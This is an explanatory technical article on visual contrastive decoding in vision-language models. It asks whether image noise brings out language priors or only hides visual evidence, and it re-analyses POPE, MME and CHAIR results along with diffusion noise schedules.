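# Does image noise make vision-language models hallucinate, or only hide the evidence? A confound in tests of contrastive decoding

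## What contrastive decoding does and what is in dispute

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is a technique for reducing hallucination in vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) without retraining them. In this literature, a hallucination is an answer that asserts something the image does not support, most often an object that is not there. Leng, Zhang and colleagues proposed VCD in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). The model scores the possible next words twice, once using the image (the clean pass) and once using a copy covered in random noise (the noisy pass), and VCD uses the difference between the two sets of scores to choose each word.

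The rationale for VCD is that noise makes the model hallucinate more, so subtracting the noisy pass should remove hallucinations. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) reject this premise in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They argue that noise makes the model overlook parts of the image and answer from what remains visible, and that the resulting mistakes are not hallucinations. If they are right, VCD is subtracting errors other than hallucinations, and any improvement in its benchmark scores needs another explanation.

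### How the model picks a word

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical vision-language model as an image encoder, a language model, and a network that connects them. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. The connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the image and question as one sequence.

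The rest is ordinary text generation. For every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word), the model computes a logit, a raw score for that word coming next. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Only differences between logits matter, so a word whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The model then picks a word, appends it to the text and starts again.

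There are two basic ways to pick the next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If "Yes" has 60% and "No" has 40%, greedy decoding answers "Yes" every time, and sampling answers "No" in about four runs out of ten. Some randomness is useful in open-ended writing because greedy text tends to be repetitive, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of decoding methods. On a yes-or-no question, randomness mostly lowers accuracy, because a model that gives the correct answer the higher probability will still sometimes draw the wrong one.

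The image enters this process only at the start, and a decoder trained on text produces the words. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that this design makes object hallucination possible. Before it processes any image, the decoder has a language prior, which is a set of expectations from text and common co-occurrences. It expects, for example, that tables come with chairs and that bananas are yellow. When the visual evidence is weak, this prior may determine the answer.

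### The subtraction

For each candidate word, VCD computes

VCD score = (1 + α) × clean logit − α × noisy logit

and turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way. The same formula, rearranged, is the clean logit plus α times (clean logit − noisy logit). The difference in brackets is the contrastive adjustment: positive for words that the noise made less likely, negative for words that it made more likely. Setting α to 0 gives back normal decoding; Leng and colleagues used α = 1. They made the noisy copy by adding Gaussian noise over T small steps, so that a higher T leaves less of the picture.

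The output of contrastive decoding depends heavily on the noisy pass, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked whether a beach photograph contains a surfboard. There is no surfboard, and the only candidate words are "Yes" and "No". The clean pass gives "Yes" a slightly higher probability than "No". The table shows two possible noisy passes, with α = 1.

| Invented logits | Yes | No | Answer under greedy decoding |
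|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 2.0 | 1.6 | "Yes" (60%), wrong |
| Noisy pass A | 3.0 | 1.0 | "Yes" (88%), wrong |
| VCD with A | 1.0 | 2.2 | "No" (77%), right |
| Noisy pass B | 0.5 | 2.5 | "No" (88%), right |
| VCD with B | 3.5 | 0.7 | "Yes" (94%), wrong |

In pass A, the noise obscures almost everything except the beach. Because beaches suggest surfboards, the model leans further toward "Yes", and subtracting that gain corrects the error. In pass B, the noise removes whatever the model had mistaken for a surfboard in the clean pass, so it answers "No", and the subtraction makes the model far more confident in its false "Yes" than before.

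In general, with two candidate words and α = 1, VCD doubles the clean lead of "Yes" over "No" and subtracts the noisy lead. Greedy VCD therefore reverses an answer only if the noisy pass gives the same answer with more than twice the lead. The dispute is over whether noise more than doubles the lead of "Yes" when the object is absent, as it must for VCD to remove a false "Yes".

Plain subtraction has a known defect, and VCD comes with a plausibility constraint to contain it. A word stays in the running only if its clean-pass probability is at least β times that of the top word; the constraint discards all others, whatever their VCD score. Leng and colleagues set β = 0.1. In the two-word case this eliminates the trailing word once its probability falls below one in eleven, or its logit trails by more than about 2.3. At that point nothing in the noisy pass can change the answer. (The constraint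 also makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, a side effect that matters a good deal for the reported gains.)

### Where the idea came from

The subtraction and the constraint come from work on plain text. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran a large language model, the "expert", alongside a small one, the "amateur", and favoured words whose log-probability under the large model most exceeded that under the small one. One of their pairs had 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so a word that is just as probable under the small model may be one of these errors. In one example, the large model gave high probability to repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", but the contrast favoured the correct continuation, "1961", which had a probability of only 0.1 under the large model.

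The same example shows why the method needs a constraint. The large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model gave it a far lower one, so it had the largest difference of any token. The method can also score an obvious token too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference is almost zero and a bad continuation can score higher.

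VCD keeps this method but replaces the small model with the same model given a noisy version of the image, which changes what the subtraction measures. The small text model differs from the large one in everything it has learned, and anyone who reads its output can see the repetition. In VCD, the two passes share all their weights, and so their grammar and language prior. Only the image differs, so the contrastive adjustment measures how much the detail destroyed by the noise had contributed to a word's score. The 2022 paper includes a similar method as a special case, in which one model plays both roles and the amateur gets a shortened context. The difference then measures how much the missing context raises the odds of the continuation.

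However, the image can also contribute to a wrong answer. If a dark shape on the sand pushed the clean pass toward "surfboard", the adjustment counts that as visual support for "Yes", even if there is no surfboard. Li and colleagues also say that the amateur should exhibit the behaviour one wants to weigh down. This is easy to confirm for a small text model, but for a noisy image, someone has to show that the extra errors are hallucinations.

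### Two readings of a noisy pass

The definition of hallucination describes the answer, not its cause. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues separated two likely causes in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A captioning model may misclassify what it sees, or it may rely too heavily on a language prior, meaning which words tend to go together. In one example, a caption puts a fork beside a plate of broccoli. A text-only model predicted the fork and an image-only model did not, which suggests that the fork came from the prior. The benchmark *HallusionBench* (2023) similarly distinguishes visual illusion from knowledge hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes the split as one between failures of perception and strong priors that override the visual evidence, and VCD targets the priors.

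A lost-evidence error, by contrast, is a wrong answer given because the noise has hidden the detail needed to answer the question. The answer is wrong about the original photograph but may be reasonable for the noisy copy, which is the only image the model received. A person looking at that copy might well give the same answer.

Leng and colleagues hold the *prior reading* of a noisy pass. They argue that as the image becomes less certain, the model relies more on what text and training data have taught it to expect, so the noisy pass produces many hallucinations driven by these priors. Yin and colleagues hold the *lost-evidence reading*, in which noise removes local details more or less at random and the model reports on what remains. They add that hallucinations often occur because the model fails to tie a concept in the question to the right part of the image, and subtracting an overly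 strong prior would not correct that failure.

A weaker defence of VCD does not need noise to induce any hallucinations. *MAD* (2026), which extends contrastive decoding to other kinds of input, offers the intuition that words grounded in the image show a large logit gap between the clean and the degraded input. If noise lowers the logits of supported words more than those of unsupported ones, the subtraction favours the supported words even when every mistake in the noisy pass comes from lost evidence. Refuting the prior reading therefore does not by itself refute VCD. But the defence works only if the gap is larger for true words than for false ones. This may not hold for misperceptions, because a misperceived object is also based on pixels and loses its support when noise obscures them.

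### Why the readings overlap

When noise hides the evidence, a model can respond in different ways. It may guess from its prior and report an object that it cannot see. This is a hallucination, and both readings describe it: the noise hid the evidence, and the model then relied on its prior. The model may instead answer "No" because it finds no such object. That answer is a miss if the object is in the original photograph, but it invents nothing. Or the model may undercount, answering three when the photograph shows five cups but only three are still discernible. Only the first response is a hallucination, but a benchmark that scores the noisy pass against the original photograph marks all three wrong.

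Experiments that deliberately remove evidence produce more than one of these responses. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) took questions about objects that were in the image and blacked out the object. With the object's whole bounding box black, the yes-rate (the share of questions that a model answers "Yes") was still 44% to 84% across seven models, against 93% to 99% on the intact images. The rates were higher when only the object's own pixels were blacked out, but the outline can then still reveal the object. When an unrelated object replaced the original, the yes-rate was still 27% to 63% across six models. So context sustains some "Yes" answers after the object is gone, consistent with the prior reading. Blacking out the box also changed many answers from "Yes" to "No", as expected if the models were accurately reporting what the damaged picture showed.

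Some models decline to answer. Lan and colleagues offered an explicit "unknown" option and mixed the images with 75% noise. The largest Qwen3-VL model they tested chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions, and Gemma-3-12B did so for 78%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL never chose it, and neither did LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that much of the VCD debate relies on. By contrast, *To See or To Please* (2026), which sorts the responses of nine open models into four types, classifies 93% to 98% of the Qwen3-VL cases as "robust refusal". The two studies set up their tests differently, which may fully explain the disagreement. Either way, how a model responds to a heavily degraded image depends on the model and on the answers it may give, so a finding about LLaVA-1.5 may not apply to its successors.

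### How POPE and CHAIR keep score

Most of the evidence comes from two measures. POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of them name an object that is present. The other half name an absent object, chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often accompany the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The popular and adversarial versions exist because models tend to hallucinate objects that are common or expected in the scene. In the same paper's captioning tests, about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. Leng and colleagues used a version with 27,000 questions, six for each of 500 images in every combination of three image collections and three ways of choosing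 the absent object.

A model can fail on POPE in two ways. A false yes affirms an absent object, and this is the hallucination that POPE exists to catch. A miss denies a present one. Accuracy lumps the two together: a model that always answers "Yes" and a model that always answers "No" both score 50%, although the second never invents anything. The yes-rate separates them. Because the questions split evenly,

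false-yes rate = 0.5 − accuracy + yes-rate

miss rate = 1.5 − accuracy − yes-rate

mPLUG-Owl, one of the models Li and colleagues tested on the random version, had an accuracy of 53.30% and a yes-rate of 96.23%. It therefore answered yes for about 93% of the absent objects and missed fewer than 1% of the present ones. A model with the same accuracy but a yes-rate near zero would hallucinate almost no objects and miss most of the present ones.

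CHAIR, from a 2018 paper by Rohrbach and colleagues, scores captions by comparing the objects they mention with the image's annotations, using a list of 80 object types and their synonyms. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one such object. Lower is better on both. Neither score penalizes omissions, which is reasonable because captions are summaries, but this makes both sensitive to how much a model mentions. A decoding method can therefore appear to reduce hallucination merely by making captions shorter. When Li, Du and colleagues changed their instruction from "a short caption" to "a brief description", the average caption from the original LLaVA grew from 64 to 91 words, and its CHAIR-S rose from 32.7 to 62.7.

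### What each reading predicts

Lower POPE accuracy on noisy images fits both readings and so decides nothing. The readings part company over the kind of error.

| Noisy pass | If noise brings out the prior | If noise hides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an absent object | More false yeses, chiefly for objects common in such scenes | No more false yeses than on the clean image, perhaps fewer |
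| Question about a present object | Misses chiefly where the object is unusual for the scene | More misses in general, most of all for small or faint objects |
| Counting | Drift toward the number usual for such a scene, up or down | Lower counts as the noise grows |
| Caption | More invented objects, typical of the scene | Fewer objects and vaguer description |

If the model's priors often lead it to answer "Yes" about absent objects in the noisy pass, VCD's subtraction should lower the false-yes rate. If the model mostly answers "No" in the noisy pass, VCD pushes it toward "Yes" whether or not the object is there, so misses should fall while false yeses hold steady or rise. POPE accuracy may still improve in that case, provided that misses outnumbered false yeses in the clean pass.

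For counts, if the noisy pass gives low numbers more probability, VCD shifts the answer towards high ones, so it should not correct an overcount from the clean pass. If the noisy pass instead gives the usual number more probability, VCD would shift the answer away from that number, which helps only when the usual number is wrong.

In captions, the prior reading implies negative adjustments for invented objects and a better CHAIR score than the same model gets without the subtraction. The lost-evidence reading does not imply that the subtraction targets invented objects. On that reading, the subtraction can improve CHAIR only if words for real objects lose more from the noise than words for invented ones. The weaker defence of VCD depends on the same condition.

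## The 2023 experiments that read noise as a cause of hallucination

Leng and colleagues posted the VCD paper online at the end of November 2023. It was a poster highlight the next year at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, according to its code repository, DAMO-NLP-SG's *Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). The paper first tries to show that noise strengthens two kinds of prior, one learned from text and one from the uneven mix of objects in the training images. It then shows that subtracting the noisy pass raises benchmark scores. The evidence for the first claim is one picture of a banana, two small bar charts and a line plot, while large tables support the second.

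### The black banana

The picture shows a black banana among colourful fruit, and the prompt is the unfinished sentence "The color of the banana is ...". Leng and colleagues give the logits of four candidate words for the clean and noisy passes. The last two columns below follow from these logits, with α = 1.

| Word | Clean logit | Noisy logit | Contrastive adjustment | VCD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
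| Black | 16.72 | 12.57 | +4.15 | 20.87 |
| Dark | 14.45 | 11.84 | +2.61 | 17.06 |
| Green | 12.30 | 13.57 | −1.27 | 11.03 |
| Yellow | 11.27 | 14.74 | −3.47 | 7.80 |

If these were the only four options, noise would cut "black" from 89% to 8% and lift "yellow" from under 1% to 68%. In a plot beside the logits, "black" loses probability and "yellow" and "green" gain it as the number of noise steps rises to 900. The authors attribute this to the language model, which they say uses its text-based guess as a "safety net" when the picture is unclear.

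That is probably right, because the words that gained are the usual colours. But the clean pass already ranks "black" first, so there is no hallucination for VCD to remove. The plausibility constraint would also have removed the wrong colours on its own, since "green" trails "black" by 4.4 and "yellow" by 5.5, both well past the cut-off of about 2.3. "Dark" narrowly survives, and the subtraction only widens the lead of "black" over it from 2.27 to 3.81.

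The example also doesn't favour either reading of noise. The model relied on a prior where noise had obscured the image, which is consistent with both readings. The prompt, a question about the banana's colour, even encourages this because it presupposes that there is a banana. On a POPE question, the same model could answer "No".

Leng and colleagues make the stronger claim that visual uncertainty "amplifies" language priors. The lead of "yellow" over "black" rises from −5.45 in the clean pass to +2.17 in the noisy pass. If this lead is the sum of the model's prior, meaning what it would expect without a picture, and the picture's contribution, noise could cause the change just by shrinking that contribution towards zero, without strengthening the prior. Running the prompt with no picture would have tested this. A lead for "yellow" of 2.17 or more would mean that the noise had only removed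 evidence. A smaller lead would mean that the noisy picture pushed the model towards "yellow", though the neighbouring fruit might be responsible, since patches of their colour may survive the noise.

Later datasets make a proper version of this test possible. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) has 575 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, based on photographs with white backgrounds, which removes the problem of the other fruit. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 such pictures and measures the prior separately, by asking both "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?". It analyses only the pictures for which the model answers the first question with the altered colour and the second with the usual colour. Adding noise to those pictures would show how often a model switches to the usual colour, how often it switches to some other colour, and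 how often it declines to answer.

Even a consistent move to the usual colour would not prove the claimed *over*-reliance on the prior, because an ideal reasoner also relies more on prior expectations when the evidence gets worse. The shift would count as over-reliance only if it were larger than the loss of evidence justifies. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) compares models with an ideal reasoner. Its experiment blurs images and scrambles the accompanying text, each at six levels, so that each source becomes unreliable by a known amount.

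The more useful test of VCD, though, starts from pictures that a model gets wrong *without* noise. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models were right 91.6% of the time when asked how many of some part a familiar subject has, but only 49.5% of the time when the image showed an unusual number. People's accuracy stayed near 100%, and most of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number. In those errors, the prior overrides clearly visible evidence, which is the failure VCD is meant to correct. The banana example cannot test whether noise more than doubles a wrong answer's lead, as VCD requires, because the model got the banana right. Bendre and colleagues later examined the adjustment for hallucinated objects directly, in captions.

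### Frequent objects and the dining table

The bar charts are more relevant because they show how often models invent objects. Leng and colleagues used MSCOCO validation images to test whether noise makes models hallucinate common objects more often, and whether it does the same for objects that usually appear with something in the picture. One chart covers person, dining table and car. The other covers person, cup and bottle, which often appear with a dining table. They report that models hallucinated all of these objects more often on the noised images.

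The charts include a clean baseline, with one bar for the original images and one for the distorted images. But the vertical axis, labelled "Hallucination Times", has no numbers, and neither the caption nor the text gives the number of images, the model, the prompt or the amount of noise. A reader cannot tell whether noise raised the count by a few per cent or multiplied it, or whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

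This is still the paper's hardest result to explain if noise only hides evidence, because models should then name fewer objects, not invent more. But the charts don't include uncommon objects for comparison. Li and colleagues had already run both tests on clean images in the POPE paper. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often appear with one made up 56% to 66% of the objects that their four models hallucinated. Common objects therefore account for most of the errors even without noise, and if noise doubled hallucinations of every object, the bars for person and cup would double too.

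Li and colleagues also used a measure that would have settled this. For each image, they calculated the share of hallucinated objects that were in the top ten, then averaged over images. A rise in the raw count alone means only that there are more errors, but a rise in this share under noise would mean that noise shifts errors towards the expected objects, as the prior reading requires.

The line plot has a similar gap. It tracks LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, without VCD, as the noise goes from 0 to 999 steps. Accuracy falls, and so does the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that the model finds). Leng and colleagues conclude that hallucination gets worse. But a model that merely misses more objects also loses accuracy and F1. Because POPE's questions split evenly, the two scores together determine which error is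 growing:

recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

At 50% accuracy, a model that always answers "Yes" has an F1 of 67%, and one that always answers "No" has an F1 of zero. The plot has no printed values, so a reader cannot do the calculation precisely, and the authors did not report the split.

### Gains on POPE

The benchmark results are much better documented. Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, all with language models of about 7 billion parameters, and averaged five runs. They compared ordinary sampling with sampling from VCD's adjusted probabilities. On the random MSCOCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.29% to 87.73%, with a spread between runs of about 0.4 points. It raised accuracy in all 27 combinations of model, image collection and question type. The largest gain was Qwen-VL's on the popular GQA questions, from 75.99% to 81.83%.

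The same table gives recall, which together with accuracy determines the miss rate and the false-yes rate. The percentages below are averages over the nine POPE settings.

| Model | Decoding | Accuracy | Misses | False yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Sampling | 79.8 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 82.3 | 13.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-VL | Sampling | 81.7 | 25.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-VL | VCD | 85.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
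| InstructBLIP | Sampling | 76.3 | 16.9 | 30.5 |
| InstructBLIP | VCD | 80.1 | 15.8 | 24.0 |

With VCD, both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL hallucinated more objects in all nine settings. In the headline result, LLaVA-1.5's misses fell from 27.2% to 16.7%, while its false yeses rose from 6.2% to 7.8%. Qwen-VL's largest gain also came with slightly more false yeses, up from 19.4% to 20.4%. Leng and colleagues do note that better recall drives the improvement for these two models, which they describe as a greater ability to detect objects that are present. That may be a real benefit, but it is not the reduction in hallucination named in the paper's title.

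InstructBLIP is the exception, as its false yeses fell in all nine settings, which the prior reading predicts. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) reports that InstructBLIP tends to answer "Yes" more when the image is noisy or low in resolution. This may explain the difference, because subtracting the noisy pass then pushes the model towards "No". Some of the drop may also come from the plausibility constraint rather than the subtraction.

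The appendix of the Leng and colleagues preprint lists MSCOCO results for a 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, and its VCD rows match those of the 7-billion model in every digit, including the spreads. One set is presumably a copying error. VCD cut false yeses on MSCOCO by 6 to 7.5 points if the numbers belong to the smaller model, and by 1 to 2.5 points if they belong to the larger one. False yeses fell either way, and that drop is the best evidence for the prior reading, but its size is uncertain on MSCOCO, which makes up a third of the benchmark.

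### Gains on MME and in descriptions

MME is a broader set of yes-or-no tests, with two questions per image. Each task's score, out of 200, is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. Leng and colleagues used four tasks to test for hallucination: existence, count, position and colour. VCD raised the total for LLaVA-1.5 from 565.33 to 604.66, for Qwen-VL from 587.33 to 596.67, and for InstructBLIP from 380.33 to 447.67. The InstructBLIP gain is the paper's headline 18% improvement. The baselines varied by 31 to 40 points between runs, so Qwen-VL's gain of 9 is indistinguishable from zero, and LLaVA-1.5's gain of 39 is not much larger than the spread of its baseline. Position scores fell slightly for two of the three models.

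GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, also graded longer answers on a set of 24 images. It rated the answers produced with VCD higher for all three models. LLaVA-1.5's answers scored 4.15 out of 10 for accuracy with VCD and 3.23 without it. In one example, ordinary sampling added a dining table and a fork to a painting of a seated dog, and VCD's description had neither. These objects tend to go with chairs, so a prior would be likely to supply them. However, each description is a single random draw, and a second draw without VCD might also have omitted the fork.

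### Does more noise give a better contrast?

If noise brings out the hallucinations that VCD subtracts, more noise should help, at least up to a point. Leng and colleagues varied the number of noise steps T for LLaVA-1.5 on MME. They report total scores for the four hallucination tasks and for all ten perception tasks. Subtracting the first total from the second gives the total for the other six tasks, which cover posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks, artworks and printed text.

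| Decoding | Four hallucination tasks | Other six perception tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 565.33 ± 32.92 | 713.86 |
| VCD, T = 200 | 586.67 ± 11.67 | 724.80 |
| VCD, T = 500 | 591.67 ± 36.06 | 749.22 |
| VCD, T = 700 | 578.89 ± 19.17 | 760.15 |
| VCD, T = 999 | 557.78 ± 1.92 | 788.03 |

On the hallucination tasks, the score peaks at 500 steps, and at 999 it is about 8 points below ordinary sampling. The spreads are too large for this to prove harm, since even the 34-point fall from the peak is about the size of one spread, but there is no sign of a benefit at 999 steps either. (The score for the 500-step row is 591.67 in this table but 604.66 in the main results, which nominally use the same settings.) The six tasks not chosen as tests of hallucination improved at every step. Those differences are noisy too, but their direction is the opposite of what the rationale predicts.

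The VCD experiments used 500 noise steps for MME and 999 for POPE, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. So the POPE gains come from a noise level at which VCD gave no measurable improvement on MME's hallucination tasks. One defence is that a very noisy pass no longer makes the same mistakes as the clean pass, so subtracting it doesn't remove them. That is plausible, but it abandons the simple version of the rationale, that a noisier image makes a better contrast. The experiments did not vary the noise level with VCD running on POPE, which would have been the obvious check.

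It is also unclear how much of the picture is left after T noise steps. In Leng and colleagues' formula, each step multiplies the image by the square root of 1 − γ and adds fresh noise, with γ = 0.1. Taken literally, this leaves about 0.003% of the original signal after 200 steps, so every row of the ablation would use pure static. The experiments almost certainly added noise more slowly. The noise function in the DAMO-NLP-SG usage example takes the image and the number of steps, but not γ. Lee and colleagues also found that a model's predictions on noised images remain close to those on the originals, which could not happen if the picture were gone.

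Lee and colleagues also tried a contrast with no image at all, which leaves the model only its prior. They compared it with adding noise, with shrinking the image 32-fold and enlarging it again, and with editing the object in question into the picture. Averaged over POPE and MME for the same three models, accuracy was 78.5% without any contrast, 81.0% with noise, 82.1% with no image, 82.4% with the shrunken image and 81.4% with the edited one. Removing detail therefore worked at least as well as removing the whole image. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the model's uncertainty on noised images resembled that on shrunken images, while its outputs with no image were more erratic. Noise at these levels therefore seems to act more like a loss of detail than a switch to the prior.

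## The fruit-counting example and how noise removes small details

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues give the most concrete case for treating noise as a loss of detail. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture of fruit and asked how many uncut fruits were in it. The model answered four for the original image, then three, two and zero after 100, 300 and 500 steps of diffusion noise.

Yin and colleagues use these answers to illustrate the lost-evidence reading, in which the model counts whatever fruit it can still find. They say the same failure to detect objects helps explain why a model often answers "No" to POPE questions about noised images.

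The black banana example seemed to show the opposite, but its prompt presupposed a banana, whereas a counting question lets the model answer zero. The difference between the examples may be due as much to the prompts' wording as to the noise.

### Is four the right answer?

The fruit example contradicts itself. Yin and colleagues call the model's answer for the clean image, four, a hallucination, but in the next paragraph they write that the model "correctly" answers four when it uses VCD. Neither the text nor the figure's caption gives the true number.

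If four is right, the clean pass made no mistake for VCD to fix, and the example shows only that VCD can keep a correct answer when the noisy pass undercounts. If four is wrong, VCD left the error in place. The word "correctly" is probably a slip, because the rest of the argument depends on four being wrong. Yin and colleagues go on to explain the "failure" of VCD by saying that the model did not connect the word "uncut" to the picture.

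But if the model ignores "uncut", it would count the cut fruits too, so the true number would be below four, and one of the noisy answers might be right. Suppose that three fruits are uncut, that the clean pass gives "four" a lead of 0.5 logits over "three", and that the noisy pass gives "three" a lead of 0.6. With α = 1, VCD doubles the first lead and adds the second, so "four" leads by 1.6. Subtracting a noisy pass that favored the right answer would have strengthened the error.

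The counts fall whichever label is correct, but we can't say that VCD failed on this picture without knowing the true count. The wider case against VCD doesn't depend on the fruit example. Neither Yin and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract nor the text of their conference slides mentions it. In the slides, they argue from yes-or-no questions instead.

### How the noise builds up

Whether the model could have been counting what remained visible depends on how much of the picture was left. Each noise step in Leng and colleagues' formula multiplies the pixel values by √(1 − γ) and adds fresh noise with variance γ.

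With γ = 0.1, the first step leaves a noise variance of 0.1. The second step shrinks that to 0.09 and adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.19, which is 1 − 0.9². The picture's own variance has meanwhile fallen to 0.9², or 81%, of its original value. The pattern continues, so there is no need to run the steps one by one:

noisy image = √ā × original image + √(1 − ā) × noise

Here ā is the share of the picture's variance that remains after T steps. If γ is constant, ā = (1 − γ)^T. If γ varies between steps, ā is the product of each step's 1 − γ, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls the cumulative signal-retention factor. The list of step sizes is the noise schedule. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) gives the signal-to-noise ratio as ā / (1 − ā).

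As with VCD's own noise tests, the constant γ = 0.1 cannot have produced the fruit answers. It leaves 0.9^500, or about 10⁻²³, of the picture's variance at 500 steps, and about a ten-millionth of its contrast at 300. The usage example from DAMO-NLP-SG passes images to the model as 16-bit numbers, which are spaced roughly 0.001 apart near 1, so rounding alone would erase the picture. With γ = 0.1, the difference between "two" and "zero" therefore could not reflect any detail in the photograph.

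Other results count against the literal reading. Yin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 still answered 76.7% of one set of POPE questions correctly from noised images. It would get about 50% right if the images were only static.

Neither the VCD paper nor the repository's instructions make clear which noise schedule the experiments used, so the table compares two schedules from other sources to show how much the choice matters. The first is standard in image generation. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) describes 1,000 steps with variances typically between 0.0001 and 0.02, and in the common linear version the variance rises evenly across that range. The second, from the Chinese programming tutorial *Diffusion添加噪声noise的方式有哪些*, follows an S-shaped curve from 0.00001 to 0.005 over 100 steps, which the table stretches to 1,000. Neither column measures VCD's own noise.

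| Steps T | Contrast left, constant γ = 0.1 | Contrast left, linear schedule | Contrast left, S-shaped schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 0.00001% | 63.0% | 98.1% |
| 500 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰% | 28.0% | 86.4% |
| 999 | 10⁻²¹% | 0.6% | 28.6% |

Contrast here means √ā, the factor by which differences between pixels shrink. At 999 steps, the S-shaped schedule leaves about as much of the picture as the linear one does at 500. Readers can therefore tell little about how damaged an image is from the step count unless they also know the schedule. In *Pensieve* (2024), another method for reducing hallucination, an image at step 999 is almost indistinguishable from Gaussian noise. VCD's POPE experiments also used 999 steps, but their images were not necessarily as empty.

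### Why small details go first

Diffusion noise has the same strength at every pixel. It still does not damage everything equally, because a large shape covers many pixels and the noise partly cancels out when a viewer, or a network, averages over them. Averaging over *n* pixels divides the typical size of the noise by √*n*. For a patch of uniform colour, a simple visibility score is

visibility = contrast with surroundings × √(number of pixels) × √(ā / (1 − ā))

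where the contrast is in units of the picture's standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the shape stands out no more than a typical chance fluctuation would. Below about 3 it is hard to find reliably, especially for a model that does not know where to look.

In an invented example, a 336 × 336 picture, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, contains two shapes. One is 4 × 4 pixels, perhaps a stem or a nick in the skin of a fruit. The other is 60 × 60 pixels, about the size of a whole fruit. Both differ from their surroundings by half a standard deviation.

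| Steps T | Small detail, linear | Large shape, linear | Small detail, S-shaped | Large shape, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 89 | 34 | 517 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 24 | 10 | 152 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 52 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.9 |

Under the linear schedule, the small detail is gone by 300 steps, while the large shape is still clear at 500 and disappears only towards the end. Faint shapes disappear early for the same reason. Halving a shape's contrast halves its score, and the shape would need four times the area to make up for it.

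Photographs in general behave like these two shapes, because their coarse patterns are much stronger than their fine ones. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) approximates the strength of each pattern as a power of its frequency, with a multiplier that sets the overall contrast. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures the fine patterns first. If strength falls with the square of the frequency, as it roughly does in photographs, then under both schedules in the table the finest pattern still stronger than the noise is about ten times as coarse after 500 steps as after 100. The blog post *Noise schedules considered harmful* illustrates the effect with an image of a rabbit, in which a little noise obscures only fine detail and heavy noise obscures larger structure as well.

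The image encoder makes small details even harder to detect. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides the image into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and converts each patch into a vector by taking weighted sums of its pixels. The 4 × 4 detail fills 16 of the 196 pixels in a patch. A sum whose weights match the detail exactly would give the visibility in the table, but an equal-weight average over the whole patch would lower it by a factor of 3.5. The 60 × 60 shape covers the area of about 18 patches, so later layers can combine evidence from all of them. The instructions from DAMO-NLP-SG add the noise after the image has been prepared for the model, so no later resizing smooths it away.

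How much the noise hides also depends on resolution, which complicates comparisons between models. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger image, so it takes more noise to hide the same object. *Noise schedules considered harmful* states that doubling an image's width and height has the same effect as quadrupling the signal-to-noise ratio. InstructBLIP takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and Qwen-VL takes 448 × 448. If Leng and colleagues used one schedule for both, the same T hid considerably less detail in Qwen-VL's images.

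### What one picture can show

All this makes the lost-evidence reading of the fruit example plausible. Smaller or fainter fruits would disappear first, and the count would fall as the noise grew. It is less clear that the model could not see the fruit at 500 steps. Under the linear schedule, a whole fruit might still be visible as a blurry blob that doesn't show whether it was cut. Under the S-shaped schedule, a person would probably see the fruit easily. An answer of zero would then mean that the evidence was still in the picture, but the model missed it because its encoder learned mostly from clean photographs and handles noise badly.

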